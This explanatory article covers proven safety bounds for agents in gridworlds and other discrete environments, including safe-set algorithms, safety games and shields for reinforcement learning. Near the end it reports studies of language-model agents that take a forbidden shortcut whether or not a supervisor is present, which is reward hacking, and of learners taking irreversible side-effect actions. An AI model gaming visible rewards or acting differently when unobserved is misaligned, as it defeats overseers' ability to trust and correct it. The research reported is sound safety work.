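# Guaranteed safety bounds for one or several agents in discrete environments

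## What a guaranteed safety bound says and what it assumes

A guaranteed safety bound is a proven limit on the harm an agent can encounter or cause in a model of its environment. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, a delivery drone or a program that learns by trial and error. These bounds are easiest to prove in discrete environments, which have finitely many situations and where time advances in steps, because a computer can list the situations and check them.

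A *state* is a complete description of the environment at one moment. An *action* is something the agent can choose to do in a state, and a *transition* is the resulting change of state. The *state graph* has one vertex for each state and one edge for each possible transition. When an action can have more than one outcome, the usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action in each state leads to next states with fixed probabilities. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses an MDP to model a drone flying between buildings in wind. If the drone heads north from a certain cell, it reaches the next cell north with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it diagonally into a wall. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, whether a person wrote it or a machine learned it.

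Many examples in this field are *gridworlds*, environments made of square cells that hold agents and objects, where agents move between neighbouring cells. Burns and Tang (2022), in *Detecting danger in gridworlds using Gromov's Link Condition*, label every cell as agent, object or floor, so a state is a full set of labels. An agent may step only into an empty cell that shares a side with its own. One agent alone in a 3×3 room has nine states and twelve possible moves between them, and its state graph looks like the room. With more agents, the graph soon becomes too large to draw. Burns and Tang count about 10²⁹ states for 50 agents in a 10×10 room.

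The designer labels the states that the agent must not reach as *harmful states*, because the graph itself does not distinguish lava from floor.

### Safety and liveness

"Never enter a harmful state" is an example of what computer scientists call a safety property. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as the set of runs that satisfy it. P is a *safety property* if every run outside P has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, whose every continuation is also outside P. If the requirement is that a robot never touches lava, a run up to the moment the robot touches the lava is a bad prefix.

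Requirements with deadlines fall into the same class. For "reach the charger within 30 moves", a run of 30 moves that has missed the charger is already a bad prefix. Without the deadline, the requirement becomes a *liveness property*. Something good must eventually happen, and every finite run has some continuation in which it does. A robot that has wandered for a million moves may still reach the charger, so no finite run can establish that it has failed. A finite run can confirm that the robot has succeeded, and *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) calls properties that can be confirmed this way "guarantee" properties.

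A program that watches a system as it runs can detect a safety violation but, as *Reactive Safety* (2011) points out, can never conclude from a finite run that a liveness property has failed. Safety is also simpler to check in advance than liveness, because it only requires checking whether any path in the state graph leads to a bad state.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "cross the room to the charger without touching lava" splits into "touch no lava before the charger" and "get there eventually". A safety bound covers only the first part, so a robot that never moves satisfies it. The division shifts a little once the possible moves are fixed, because Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness lets any state follow any other. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a drone with a flat battery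 will not reach its destination, so the liveness requirement to get there implies a safety requirement not to drain the battery on the way.

### Four forms of bound

Write s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the successive states of a run, and B for the set of harmful states. The simplest bound is absolute:

On every run that the model allows, sₜ ∉ B for all t.

Suppose one corner of a room holds lava and only two moves lead into it. A robot whose controller refuses both moves will never touch the lava. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) counts a policy as safe only if every run it can generate is safe, so one unsafe run makes the policy unsafe, even if that run's probability is one in a billion.

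Where the floor is slippery, an absolute bound may be out of reach, and a designer can settle for a limit on probability:

Pr(sₜ ∈ B for some t) ≤ p.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a gridworld in which an agent must pass a lava field on ground where it sometimes slips. The safety query Pmin=? [F "AgentLava"] computes the smallest probability, over all policies, of ever ending up in the lava. If this minimum is 0.02, some policy keeps the risk down to 2 per cent, but the result does not limit the risk under a careless policy. A bound for a learning agent whose choices nobody can predict must use the worst policy that the safeguards still permit.

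A bound can also have an end date:

On every run that the model allows, sₜ ∉ B for all t ≤ k.

A robot six moves from the nearest lava cannot touch it within five, so it is certain to avoid lava over a horizon of five steps. Könighofer and colleagues combine the horizon with a probability, requiring the chance of harm within h steps to stay below some ε. They use a finite horizon because a mishap with a small fixed chance at every step becomes certain over an unlimited future. At 1 per cent per step, the chance of at least one mishap in 100 steps is about 63 per cent. They suggest setting h to the length of the mission or the battery life.

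The last form concerns several agents, and it bounds how far they need to see:

If two agents are more than d moves apart, they cannot collide before they next look.

On a grid, each agent moves at most one cell per step, so the gap between two agents shrinks by at most two cells per step. This means d = 2 is enough if they look after every step, and d = 4 is enough if each commits to two steps at a time. Burns and Tang also arrive at a line of sight of four moves, using the curvature of a space built on the state graph.

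Much of the literature on safe learning uses a weaker limit than any of these. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the prevalent approach, which caps a policy's expected total cost and discounts later costs by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.9, a crash at step 50 counts about 0.5% as much as a crash at the start, so a policy that is certain to crash at step 50 still meets a cost limit of 0.01. The survey contrasts such limits with constraints that must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance between cars.

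### A theorem about a model

Once proved, each of the four statements is a theorem about the model. It applies to a real room only if the model's states, moves and harm labels are right.

The model's states can omit something that matters for safety. Könighofer and colleagues recommend leaving out features that are irrelevant to safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination, because a smaller model is easier to check. But somebody has to judge which features are irrelevant, and if the model leaves out a second drone, no proof about the model will prevent a collision with it. The model's moves can be wrong if the floor is wetter than the designer thought. Its labels can also be wrong. If the designer marked a hole as floor, the proof doesn't rule out the agent entering it. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this last gap. A proof can ensure that the agent never reaches a state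 marked "collision", but not that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Burns and Tang likewise warn against hasty use of their result outside the assumptions they state.

Describing the wind is also a modelling decision. Könighofer and colleagues model the wind in the same drone grid in two ways, either with probabilities assigned to its outcomes or as an opponent that may pick any possible outcome. Under the second model, a cell from which the wind could force a crash counts as dangerous, however unlikely the gust. This model needs no data on how often the wind blows, and a bound proved under it holds for any frequency of gusts, but it still needs the full list of what the wind can do. In one of their simulations, a second drone plays the opponent and tries to cause a collision. The protected agent never violated safety, during training or afterwards. This is good evidence that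 the method provides the guarantee stated in the theorem, but it is a weak test of the model, because a simulation contains no real wind that could behave differently.

### Soundness and permissiveness

A safety bound can hold and still be useless if the method that guarantees it forbids too much. A method is *sound* if nothing it allows breaks the bound, and *permissive* to the extent that it keeps the behaviour that was already safe. For example, if a room has lava in one corner, forbidding a robot to move is sound but rules out almost all of the robot's safe behaviour.

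The tension is clearest with a *shield*, a component that removes or replaces actions that would break a proved safety bound. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver a package past buildings, with a 5 per cent chance at each step that the wind would displace it. They compared shields that allowed a risk of 0, 3 or 5 per cent over 20 steps. With the 0 per cent shield, the drone went all the way round a building and ended with a lower reward. The other two shields let it fly between the buildings, a little further from the walls than an unshielded drone would. The drone also crashed more often in training with these two shields, as expected from their higher risk thresholds.

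*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shield can block every unsafe policy and allow every safe one when the permitted probability of harm is zero. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, the paper proves with a five-state counterexample that no such shield exists in general.

A shield cannot always enforce a limit on the probability of harm without interfering with policies that meet the limit. For example, an agent on a grid slides across ice and stops on the left or the right with equal probability. On either side it can step onto floor or into lava, and the limit on the probability of harm is 0.5. The policy "lava if left, floor if right" meets the limit exactly, as does "floor if left, lava if right", but "lava on both sides" is certain to cause harm. If the agent stops on the left and heads for the lava, a shield that blocks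 the move interferes with the first policy. A shield that allows the move must block the lava step on the right to rule out "lava on both sides", which interferes with the second policy. This happens because the probability of harm depends on all possible runs, while the shield has information only about the current run and no record of what the agent would have done on the other side. Absolute bounds avoid the problem because they never let a lower risk on one branch offset a higher risk on another.

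### One at a time, or all at once

A safety bound for several agents depends a good deal on who moves when. In Burns and Tang's gridworld, each edge of the state graph moves one agent into an empty cell. Agents that start in separate cells therefore remain in separate cells after any number of moves, which proves the absolute bound that two agents never collide.

The proof assumes that each agent has up-to-date information about the room when it moves. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020), a paper on software for training several agents together, describes what happens otherwise. Alice and Bob both observe the room and decide to step into the same empty square. The program processes Alice first, so she gets the square and Bob acts on an outdated observation. Game code has to break the tie somehow, but two robots on a warehouse floor have nothing to break it and collide. The danger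 comes from acting on outdated information, not from whether moves are modelled as simultaneous or in turn. Terry and colleagues prove that any game of either kind has an equivalent of the other, so neither model is more general.

When agents move together, the unit of choice is a *joint action*, which consists of one action for each agent, taken at the same time. A joint action can be harmful even when no individual action is harmful by itself, as with Alice's and Bob's steps. In a minimal example from Adalat and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe.

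When agents move simultaneously, the designer must also define a collision. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) lists the definitions used by researchers who plan routes for many robots. In a vertex conflict, two agents occupy the same place at the same time. In a swapping conflict, they trade places in one step, and in a following conflict, one enters a cell just as another leaves it. Most search-based planners forbid swapping and allow following, while other research traditions forbid both. *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) lists only vertex and edge conflicts for the classical problem and treats swapping as a kind of edge conflict. If agents enter only cells that looked empty at their last observation, vertex conflicts are the only kind left, because swapping and following both require a step into a cell that was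 visibly occupied.

### Two agents in a 3×3 room

For example, two agents in an empty 3×3 room have 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 possible states if we treat them as indistinguishable, as Burns and Tang do, so that exchanging them gives the same state. The state graph has 12 × 7 = 84 edges, because the moving agent crosses one of the room's 12 borders between cells while the other stands in any of the remaining seven cells.

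The 36 states fall into five groups according to how the agents stand to each other.

| Relative position | States | Moves apart | Empty cells that both could enter next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal neighbours | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| In line, one cell between | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| A knight's move apart | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Opposite corners | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The counts can be checked directly. Each of the 12 borders gives one side-by-side pair. The room has four 2×2 blocks with two diagonals each, which gives eight diagonal pairs. Each of the three rows and three columns gives one pair in line, for a total of six. A knight's move joins opposite corners of a 2×3 block, and the room has two horizontal and two vertical blocks of this size, which gives eight more pairs. The last two pairs are the opposite corners of the room.

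If the agents move one at a time, none of the 36 states is dangerous. If they move together, each into a cell that looked empty, they can collide in one step from 14 of the states: the eight where they are diagonal neighbours and the six where they are in line with one cell between them. Agents side by side are safe for that step, since two neighbouring cells on a grid never share a neighbour. Agents a knight's move apart or in opposite corners are also safe for one step, but not if each commits to two. For example, agents in opposite corners can both plan a route that ends in the centre, and each route looks clear when it is planned.

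## Computing the safe set for a single agent

To keep an agent safe, a controller sometimes has to block earlier steps as well as the last step into a harmful state. Suppose a robot moves along a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. Cell 5 holds lava and is the only harmful state. Cell 4 is ice, and whatever the robot tries to do there, it slides into cell 5, so a safe controller has to keep it out of cell 4 as well.

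The *safe set* is the largest set of states from which some choice of actions avoids harmful states for ever, whatever the environment does. A short algorithm computes it:

1. Start with all the states that the designer has not labelled harmful.
2. Delete every state in which each available action may lead outside the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

In the corridor, the algorithm starts with {1, 2, 3, 4}. The first pass deletes cell 4, because every action there leads to cell 5. In the second pass, "right" at cell 3 leads to cell 4, which is now outside the set, but "left" leads to cell 2, so cell 3 stays. The second pass deletes nothing, so the safe set is {1, 2, 3}. A shield built from this set allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the set. Here it forbids only "right" at cell 3.

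One deletion can lead to another. If the floor sloped so that the robot could only move right from cell 3, the second pass would delete cell 3 too. Because of the word "may" in step 2, the algorithm would delete cell 4 even if every action there had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of sliding the robot into the lava. Bounds that tolerate a small probability of harm need a different calculation.

### The safe set as a greatest fixed point

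Write S for the set of all states and Post(s, a) for the set of states that action a can lead to from state s. B is again the set of harmful states. Assume that every state offers at least one action, even if it is only waiting. For any set of states Z, define

F(Z) = {s ∉ B : some action a has Post(s, a) ⊆ Z}.

F(Z) contains the harmless states from which the agent can make sure of being in Z after one move. The algorithm computes

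Z₀ = S \ B, and then Zᵢ₊₁ = F(Zᵢ).

F is *monotone*, meaning that enlarging Z never removes anything from F(Z). Each set Zᵢ₊₁ therefore lies inside Zᵢ, so a pass can only delete states.

A set with F(Z) = Z is a *fixed point* of F. In the ice corridor, F has two fixed points, the empty set and {1, 2, 3}, and the algorithm finds the larger one. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) writes the greatest fixed point of a monotone function G as νZ.G(Z) and defines it as the fixed point that contains every set Z with Z ⊆ G(Z). In the corridor, {1, 2} is such a set because a robot could move back and forth between those two cells forever, so both cells belong to the safe set.

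The algorithm terminates because every pass except the last deletes at least one state, and there are finitely many states to delete.

The algorithm is sound because every state in the final set W has an action whose outcomes all lie in W. The last pass would have deleted any state without such an action. An agent that starts in W and always picks one of these actions therefore stays in W after every move. W contains no harmful states, so the absolute bound holds.

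W is also the largest possible safe set. Let C be the set of all states from which some policy avoids harm forever, including policies that remember the whole past. None of these states is harmful, so C lies inside Z₀. Now suppose that C lies inside Zᵢ, and take any state in C and a policy that avoids harm from it. Every state that the policy's first action can lead to is also in C, because the rest of the policy avoids harm from there. All these outcomes are therefore in Zᵢ, so the next pass keeps the state. By induction, no pass deletes a state of C, so C lies inside W. Remembering the past therefore doesn't help the agent avoid harm, since the policy that stays inside W depends only on the current state.

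The intermediate sets are also useful. *GenSys* (2021), which describes a tool for systems with infinitely many states, proves that Zᵢ is exactly the set of states from which a controller can stay safe for at least i steps. A designer who stops after 20 passes can therefore guarantee safety for only 20 steps, starting from any state in Z₂₀. With infinitely many states, the algorithm may never terminate, and the GenSys correctness theorem applies only if it does.

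A single shield can allow every action that any safe controller would take. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) defines a safety controller as a table of the actions permitted in each state, and notes that there is a *maximal* one that contains all the others.

### The cost of the computation

A literal implementation of the algorithm checks the whole state graph in every pass. With n states and m transitions, this can take n passes of up to m checks each. A one-way corridor of 1,000 cells that ends in lava is a bad case, because each pass deletes only one cell. Giannetti (2024), in *Games on Graphs*, calls this version naive.

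A faster version works backwards from the harmful states. For each state, the computer keeps a count of the actions that are still safe. When it deletes a state, it looks up the transitions that lead into that state, crosses off the actions they belong to and lowers the counts. When a state's count reaches zero, the computer deletes that state too. It handles each transition once, so the running time is proportional to n + m.

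That is about as little computation as one could hope for, but n can be enormous. In an empty 10×10 room, a robot and one drifting trolley have 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible arrangements, which a laptop can handle easily, but a robot and five identical trolleys have about seven billion.

### The environment as an opponent

The condition "whatever the environment does" turns the computation into what computer scientists call a *safety game*. The agent chooses an action, and an opponent chooses one of the action's possible outcomes. The agent wins if the game never reaches a harmful state.

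In Giannetti's version, each position belongs to the player whose turn it is to move. The computer builds the *attractor* of the harmful states, which is the set of positions from which the opponent can force harm. It starts with the harmful positions, then repeatedly adds any opponent position with a move into the set and any agent position whose moves all lead into it. As *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) explains, the agent can win from the remaining positions. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) describes these positions as a closed set, meaning that the opponent has no move out of it and the agent always has a move that stays inside.

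Giannetti gives each position in the attractor a rank, the stage at which the computer added it. From a position of rank 7, the opponent can force harm within seven moves by always moving to a position of lower rank, since the agent's moves there can only lower the rank too. Every position is therefore a win for one player or the other. So when the algorithm deletes a state, an opponent with the powers that the model allows could force harm from there, and the deletion doesn't merely reflect a failure to find a proof of safety. A real environment may be less hostile, in which case the deletion restricts the agent unnecessarily.

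For example, suppose a hostile trolley chases a robot. They take turns to move one cell, and the robot may also wait. In a closed corridor, the trolley can drive the robot to one end and catch it, so the safe set is empty. If a pillar fills the middle of a 3×3 room, the other eight cells form a ring, and the robot can circle ahead of the trolley forever. On the robot's turn, every position in which the trolley has not caught it is safe. On the trolley's turn, the robot is safe as long as the trolley is not right next to it.

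### Rules that need memory

So far, each state has been either harmful or harmless by itself, but some safety rules also depend on what happened earlier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts a robot on a 9×9 grid with four bombs and requires that it never stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The robot's position alone isn't enough to tell whether it has just arrived on the bomb or has to leave.

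A *monitor automaton* supplies the missing memory. It is a small machine that reads the run step by step and tracks only what the rule needs. For the bomb rule, four states are enough: zero, one or two consecutive steps on a bomb, and "too many", which the monitor never leaves. In the monitors that Adalat and colleagues build, a finite run ends in a bad state exactly when it is a bad prefix of the rule, meaning that every continuation breaks the rule.

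The computer then forms the product of the monitor and the environment. Each state of the product pairs an environment state with a monitor state, such as "in cell 12, after two steps on a bomb", and is harmful if its monitor state is bad. The deletion algorithm works unchanged on these pairs. With 81 cells and four monitor states, the product has at most 324 states.

Designers often write such rules in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as G ("at every step from now on") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. Software can translate a safety rule in this language into a monitor. Alshiekh and colleagues work through the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three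 seconds. One half of this last rule is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

In words, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

The product of the monitor and the tank model has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. If it opened at 94, three seconds at 2 litres per second with no outflow would fill the tank to 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could drain the tank in three seconds. The limits of 93 and 4 are not written into the rules but result from the deletion algorithm, which removes the states from which safety can no longer be guaranteed.

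### Shields before and after the choice

In 2015, Bloem and three co-authors proposed attaching a shield to a system to enforce safety rules while it runs. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. They describe two places where the shield can be added.

At every step, a *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of the actions whose outcomes all lie in the safe set, and the agent picks one. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions, in which case the post-posed shield takes the first safe one. Könighofer and colleagues call the two designs pre-shielding and post-shielding.

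A shield that corrects actions after the agent chooses them works with any agent, even one that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. If the agent is still learning, the designer must decide what it should learn from a correction. The designer can punish the agent for the unsafe choice or credit that choice with the reward the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent may settle on a policy full of unsafe choices, because it is never penalized for them. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases, since even punishment doesn't guarantee that unsafe actions disappear from the final policy.

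They prove that their shields are correct and interfere minimally. Correctness means that the agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one allowed action. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, that action would create a non-zero probability of breaking the rule whatever the agent did afterwards. A more lenient shield would therefore be unsafe in at least one such environment.

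Both proofs rely on a model that covers everything the environment can do, though the model can be much coarser than the environment. In one experiment, a simulated car drives around a block in a world of 480×480 pixels, and the shield's only input is which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall. If the environment does something the model excludes, the construction counts the play as won by the agent, whatever happens next. This convention is sensible for solving the game, but it means the safety guarantee lapses at that moment.

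Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the 9×9 grid with bombs and 0.6 seconds for a 15×9 grid in which another agent circled the centre. On the grids, only the agents without shields received negative rewards. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded agents also tended to learn faster, partly because they learned about at least two actions from each correction. How the agent learned from corrections also mattered. On the 15×9 grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best path. In *Seaquest*, an Atari game about a submarine, the shield prevented violations without changing how well the agent learned to play.

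Alshiekh and colleagues say the method's main downside is that it needs a model. One alternative is to learn which states are dangerous. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) let an agent collide with a moving obstacle in a 10×10 practice grid and recorded the states up to two steps before each collision. They trained a classifier on these records and used it in new 15×15 grids to decide when the agent should switch to a cautious fixed policy. The agent broke the safety rule much less often, but the classifier was at best 92 per cent accurate, and a single misjudged state can be enough for a collision. The classifier only estimates the danger zone, and none of the proofs above apply to it.

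### Shielding in current practice

Using a shield long required writing a formal model by hand and connecting specialist software to the learning program. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* removes much of this work for gridworlds. It introduces MiniGridSafe, a collection of environments with hazards such as slippery tiles and hostile agents, and TempestPy, a Python library that computes shields. The software translates a MiniGridSafe environment into PRISM, a modelling language for probabilistic systems, so the shield's model matches the environment by construction. This removes a common source of error, but it is possible only because the environment is itself a program.

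In one of these environments, an agent must reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling blue adversary. The adversary follows a fixed route, but in the model it can make any move. The permitted risk is zero, so the shield allows exactly the actions that keep the agent in the game's safe set. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, loses 1 if the adversary catches it, and loses 0.01 per step.

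Over five training runs, the shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and stayed clear of the adversary. The unshielded agents never learned to avoid it; their rewards stayed low and the number of catches kept rising. The comparison slightly favors the shield, because the shielded agent starts with full knowledge of the rules of the chase, while the unshielded agent has to learn them by getting caught. But this advantage is also the practical reason to use a shield when a model is already available, since the agent then doesn't have to learn the rules through accidents.

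A shield can do little to protect an agent that starts outside the safe set. If no action meets the permitted risk, TempestPy falls back on the actions with the lowest risk, and the original guarantee no longer holds. The software also stores every state individually, which restricts it to small environments. Its developers plan to move to symbolic methods, which represent large sets of states with formulas.

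### Harm that nobody labelled

All of these methods avoid only the harm that somebody has labelled. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, includes environments in which the agent has to avoid harm that its reward does not penalize. Each environment has two scores. The agent receives the *reward function* R as it learns, but never observes the *performance function* R*, which measures what the designer wants, including safety. The paper calls a task a specification problem when R and R* differ, and a robustness problem when they are the same. Robustness problems are difficult for other reasons, for instance because a lava lake has moved since training.

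One specification problem concerns side effects. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses 1 point per step. If it pushes the box down, it reaches the goal in five steps and earns 45, but the box gets permanently stuck in a corner. If it walks around and pushes the box to the right, it needs seven steps and earns 43, and the box can still be moved back. The performance function subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one stuck against a wall, so the first route scores only 35. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) report in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* that both learning algorithms they tested, A2C and Rainbow, took irreversible actions here.

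If a designer labelled every state with the box in a corner as harmful, the deletion algorithm would solve this task immediately, because the agent and the box have only about a hundred possible arrangements. Without those labels, the algorithm would allow the short route. Leike and colleagues argue that writing down all such constraints is laborious and brittle, and is unlikely to scale to richer environments. They would prefer to give the agent a general tendency to avoid side effects, perhaps by penalising changes it cannot undo. But some irreversible changes are wanted, such as cooking an egg for someone who asked for one. A computer can find the irreversible moves in a known state graph, but it cannot determine which of them matter.

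In another of their environments, which is the easier case, a robot that is not waterproof crosses an island and receives its distance to the nearest water at every step. A shield suits this task well because the designer has already identified the hazard.

More capable agents still need the labels. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text and tested four language models from 2025 without telling them the objective or the safety rules. In one environment, a shortcut goes over a tile that the agent should never use, but the visible reward penalises crossing it only when a supervisor is present. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. Some of this gap reflects the missing instructions more than bad behaviour. But training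 smaller models directly on the visible reward widened the gap, and this held for models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

The agent could also work out the missing rules from warnings. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), a language model plans its moves on the same gridworlds and receives one bit of feedback per step, which indicates only whether the step was dangerous. After every three episodes, it reviews what happened and rewrites a short list of safety rules in plain English. A person who can recognise danger but cannot explain it could in principle provide these warnings.

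After three rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median of zero warnings in all five environments. In the box environment, its median hidden score was 43, compared with 35 for a version that reflected on reward alone. The method also tolerated many false alarms. When half of all harmless steps triggered a warning, the hidden score fell by 15 per cent on average, but by 59 per cent in the environment with the absent supervisor.

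These are good results for such a sparse signal, but inferred rules do not guarantee safety. Even with accurate warnings, the agent was still pushing the box into the corner at the end of at least one of the three runs in the box environment. A language model can break its own rules, whereas a shield removes the forbidden action. Gallego also notes that the rules cover only failures the agent has experienced, and that the experiments did not test missed warnings, which could leave blind spots.

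The box environment contains an example of such a gap. One inferred rule for cells that hold a box is "entering from the north is dangerous; entering from the west is safe". The second half is true of the first push from the west, which moves the box one cell to the right, but a second push would move it into the upper right corner, where it would be stuck permanently. An agent on the seven-step route never makes that second push, so no warning corrects the rule. If a designer reads the rule, recognises the real hazard and labels every state with a box in a corner as unsafe, the deletion algorithm checks all the arrangements and blocks both the push from the north and the second push from the west.

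## Bounding the probability of harm, with known and estimated dynamics

If an agent can slip into lava from every cell of a grid, the safe set is empty, and a designer can at most prove an upper bound on the probability of harm.

The first thing to compute is the smallest chance that any policy can achieve. Write P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and V(s) for the minimum probability, over all policies, of ever reaching a harmful state from s. These minimum probabilities satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

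V(s) = 1 if s ∈ B, and otherwise V(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) V(s′).

The sum is the average risk of the next state, and the minimum picks the action with the lowest average. Suppose a robot can either cross a wet patch, with a 2 per cent chance of sliding into lava but no further risk once across, or take a detour to a cell where the minimum risk is 1 per cent. The detour is safer, so V is 0.01. The safe set is exactly the set of states where V is 0.

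### Computing from below and from above

The usual way to solve the equation is *value iteration*. The computer starts with 1 for every harmful state and 0 for all others, puts these values into the right-hand side to get new ones, and repeats. After n rounds, the value for s is the minimum probability of harm within n steps. The values rise towards V, and the computer commonly stops when a round changes them by less than a small tolerance.

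That rule can produce a false bound. Suppose a robot is stuck on an icy ledge. At each step it falls into lava with probability 0.001, reaches firm ground with probability 0.001, and otherwise stays where it is. Both endings are equally likely, so V is 0.5. Value iteration gives 0.001 after one round and 0.001998 after two. The change is smaller than a tolerance of 0.001, so the computer stops and reports a risk of 0.2 per cent when the true risk is 50 per cent.

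A second computation, from above, fixes this. It starts with 0 in the safe set and 1 everywhere else, and its values fall towards V, so each is an upper bound. The computer stops only when the two sequences nearly meet. On the ledge, one round gives bounds of 0.001 and 0.999, and about 2,300 rounds narrow them to 0.495 and 0.505. The safe set must start at 0 because a harmless cell where the robot can only wait leads back to itself, so a starting value of 1 would never fall.

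A designer who needs only an upper bound can stop the computation from above after any round. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) builds a shield on this fact. A function β is an upper bound on V if applying the right-hand side of the equation to β raises none of its values. Anyone can check this in a single round, without trusting the program that produced β. For games that combine chance with an opponent, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* adds sound algorithms to the software behind TempestPy, which now uses sound computation by default.

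### Why a cap on each step is not enough

Once V is known, the simplest shield caps the risk of each action. TempestPy computes an action's risk as the probability of ever reaching harm if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if this risk is at or below a threshold.

The threshold applies to each step separately, so the total risk over many steps can exceed it. Suppose a path runs along a cliff for 100 cells. Each step along the edge has a 1 per cent chance of a fall, and the agent can always move inland to safety. Every edge step then has a risk of exactly 1 per cent, so a shield with a threshold of 0.01 allows all of them. An agent that walks the whole edge falls with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

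Such shields can still help a lot in practice. In a MiniGridSafe environment with a slippery cliff, the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into lava, and each slippery tile had a 10 per cent chance of pushing it sideways. Shielded agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and fell only a few times. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling throughout training. The low number of falls is partly due to the penalty for lava, though, which gave the shielded agents a separate reason to avoid the edge. An agent that earned its reward at the edge could have taken the full risk the shield permits at every step.

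One repair is to divide the total allowed risk, ε, among the steps. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a second, cautious policy as a backup and gives each step t its own limit εₜ, with the limits adding up to at most ε. The agent may take an action at step t only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below εₜ. If the backup policy is free of risk at the start, any harm must come after some last action chosen by the agent. Each such action adds less than its εₜ to the probability of harm, so the total stays below ε.

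The drawback is that the agent can't carry unused risk over to later steps. With ε = 0.05 and 100 steps, an equal division gives each step a limit of 0.0005. The shield would therefore block a single action with a 1 per cent probability of harm, even if the agent took no other risk in the entire run. For runs without an end, the limits must shrink towards zero, so even an agent that has been careful for a long time is eventually allowed almost no risk.

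### Keeping accounts over the whole run

A shield can do better if it keeps a record of the risk already taken. Heck and colleagues develop several such designs, and one of their examples can be restated as an agent crossing three patches of ice. On each of the first two, the agent can take a shortcut with a 10 per cent chance of harm or a detour with none. The third patch carries a 10 per cent chance of harm whatever the agent does. The total risk is 10 per cent with two detours, 19 per cent with one shortcut and 27.1 per cent with two. Under a limit of 20 per cent, the agent should be free to take either shortcut, but not both.

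Their *optimistic* shield measures how far the agent has departed from the safest policy. For each choice so far, it multiplies the resulting increase in minimum risk by the probability of the run reaching that point, then adds up the results. The safest policy has a risk of 10 per cent here, so the agent can add up to 10 percentage points. The first shortcut raises the minimum risk by 9 points. The second would also raise it by 9, but the agent reaches that shortcut only 90 per cent of the time, so the increase counts as 8.1. The total would be 17.1 points, so the shield blocks the second shortcut.

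The *pessimistic* shield starts from the riskiest policy instead, and the agent must reduce the risk before it can choose freely. The riskiest policy has a 27.1 per cent probability of harm, which is 7.1 points above the bound. A detour on the first patch lowers the probability by 8.1 points, so the shield forces the agent to take that detour and then allows the shortcut on the second patch.

Both shields respect the limit here because the ice never splits the agent's path. The optimistic shield fails to do so in the earlier example, where an agent slides left or right at random, with lava on both sides and a limit of 50 per cent. Entering the lava on the left adds 50 percentage points to the risk, which the optimistic shield allows. It also allows the agent to enter the lava on the right, because each run contains only one of the two choices, so it doesn't stop a policy that enters the lava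 on both sides. The pessimistic shield blocks the lava on both sides, which reduces the risk to zero even though the limit allows 50 per cent. Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, the optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit but can let others exceed it, while the pessimistic shield always enforces the limit but can block policies that meet it.

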